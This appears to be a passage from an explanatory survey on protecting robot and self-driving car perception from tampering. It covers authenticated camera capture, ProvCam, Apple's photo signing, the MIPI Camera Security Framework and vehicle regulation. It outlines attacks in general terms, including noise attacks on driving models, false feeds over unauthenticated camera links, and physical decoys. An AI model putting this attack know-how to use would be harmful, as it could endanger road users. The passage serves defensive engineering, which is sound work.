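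The cause matters more after the immediate danger has passed. After an ordinary missed detection, the car can continue once the person has left the crosswalk. A faulty lidar needs repair. If tampering is likely, the car should stop relying on that camera, because the next false image may misrepresent something no other sensor can check. *AD²* suggests halting safely or switching to a backup controller with precomputed actions such as parking, but leaves both to future work.

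Caution can lower a driving model's score even when nobody attacks. Interfuser, the other driving model in that study, has a safety controller that restricts its actions. Without an attack, it scored only 74 because it drove slowly, stopped when it didn't need to, and ran out of time about three quarters of the way along the route. Under the continuous noise attack that cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 5.4, Interfuser's score fell to 50. An attacker may also want the car to stop, and would then only need to make its sensors conflict.

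### Cameras that authenticate their frames

These comparisons can all fail together if the camera, lidar and touch readings pass through one compromised computer, because an intruder there can change every reading to match the false image. Authenticated capture is meant to prevent this by protecting the data as soon as they leave the sensor.

The camera and the receiving processor first prove their identities to each other and agree on a secret key K. For each frame, the camera then calculates a short code, called a message authentication code:

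tag = MAC(K, frame, counter)

The processor repeats the calculation and compares the tags. If an attacker has changed even one pixel, the tags will almost certainly differ, and the attacker can't calculate a new tag without K. The counter increases with every frame, so an old picture of an empty corridor fails the check even though it once had a valid tag.

A digital signature works similarly but uses two keys. The camera signs each image with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This is useful for photographs that strangers will want to verify. A robot that checks only its own cameras can use the shared-key method, which is faster.

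#### Where the key is and where the check happens

The protection depends on how securely the camera stores its private signing key, because anyone who has the key can sign any picture. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) describes how the security firm ElcomSoft extracted these keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras, which compromised their whole authentication systems.

In *ProvCam*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a prototype camera module that keeps the signing key, image processing and signing inside one unit. They explain that signing later is weaker because, if an app signs the video, much of the device's hardware and software has already had a chance to alter it. Signing in a protected area of the main processor is better, but an attacker can still replace the sensor or tamper with its connection to the processor.

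A robot's camera frames need as much protection after the tag is checked as before. Camera software normally fills in missing colours, adjusts brightness and resizes the picture before the policy receives it. Each step changes the pixels, so the original tag no longer matches. If the processor checks the tag and then passes the frame to ordinary software, an intruder can edit the frame there. The processing between the check and the policy has to run somewhere the intruder can't reach, and ideally the policy would run there too.

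Apple faced this problem with photographs. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports that Apple announced an optional photo-signing feature for the iPhone 18 Pro in September. Husain and Nguyen's *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (2026) says that the sensor generates its own key pair during manufacturing and never releases the private key. The sensor signs the raw pixels, and the phone uploads them to Apple's servers, which must first prove that they are running approved software. The servers then check the signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the result.

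Such proof identifies a program but does not show what the program does. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this on a simulated version of the system with two approved server programs. Both passed every check and returned identical pictures for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept data from which the researchers could reconstruct its small input image. They were concerned with privacy, but a robot would have the same problem, because proof that it runs an approved image-processing program does not show that the program leaves the scene unchanged.

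#### Delay

A robot must check each frame before acting on it, which rules out some designs made for recordings. ProvCam handles 1280 by 720 video at 60 frames per second with negligible delay, but it signs a summary of the whole video only when recording ends, so the signature is useful for court evidence but comes too late for a car to act on. Apple's method needs a round trip to a server.

*Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) describes an earlier camera prototype with a delay of 27 milliseconds at 640 by 480 pixels. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 38 centimetres in that time. The prototype also produced only one signature per recording. Message authentication codes suit live control better, because the camera can send one with every frame or even with each part of a frame.

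#### Standards and products for vehicles

Most phone cameras and many car cameras send their data over a connection called CSI-2. Jang notes that standard CSI-2 neither encrypts nor authenticates the pixels, so the receiving processor will accept a false video feed as if it came from the camera. The *MIPI Camera Security Framework*, published by the industry group that maintains CSI-2, the MIPI Alliance, adds component authentication, message authentication codes and optional encryption. It protects the data from the sensor chip to the processor chip, whatever cables and connecting devices lie between them.

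The framework lets manufacturers protect only part of a frame to save power and computation. An edit confined to the unprotected part would pass the check, so a camera used for safety decisions needs protection for every pixel the policy uses. Jang points out that the protection also ends at the processor. It would stop an attacker who tampers with a camera cable but not one who controls the software that handles the frames afterwards, as in Shen and colleagues' attack.

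Regulation gives carmakers a reason to adopt such a check. Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2024), in *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements*, explain that UN Regulation 155 was binding for road vehicles sold in 64 countries by July 2024. Its list of threats includes unauthorised hardware between components, replacement sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Hawkes and Wietfeldt recommend that the vehicle's control unit verify the integrity of sensor data. Both hold senior positions in MIPI Alliance, and the detailed requirements they derive from the regulation are the alliance's own.

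The main specifications came out in 2024. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* says that protection for the camera's command channel followed in December 2025. Updates planned for 2026 would halve the steps needed to set up a secure video connection, so a car could start using its cameras sooner. Only MIPI Alliance members can read the specifications. Synopsys, which designs chip components, advertises an implementation of the part that protects image data in *Securing Camera Data*. MIPI Alliance says the framework could also suit machine vision outside cars, but it names no robot that uses it.

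#### True signatures on misleading scenes

Authentication shows that a frame came from a particular sensor and that nobody has changed it since. It does not cover anything that happens before the sensor produces the data. If an attacker holds a screen in front of the lens, the camera will sign a picture of the screen. The radio interference that added false people to CCD images changed the signal before the camera digitized it, so a camera that signed its output would sign the false people too.

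Independent measurements can catch some of these cases. A life-size cardboard cutout of a pedestrian produces a correctly signed image of what looks like a person, but a depth sensor measures a flat surface and a thermal camera should detect no body heat. Stickers, printed patches and chalk marks are harder to catch because they look flat in the image and are flat in reality.

If someone leaves a real box in a corridor to make a delivery robot turn back, checking the camera image against other evidence will reveal no discrepancy. The camera's signature is valid, lidar measures the correct distance to the box, and the robot can touch it. The robot perceives the box correctly but still has to decide whether to turn back, go around it or ask someone to move it.
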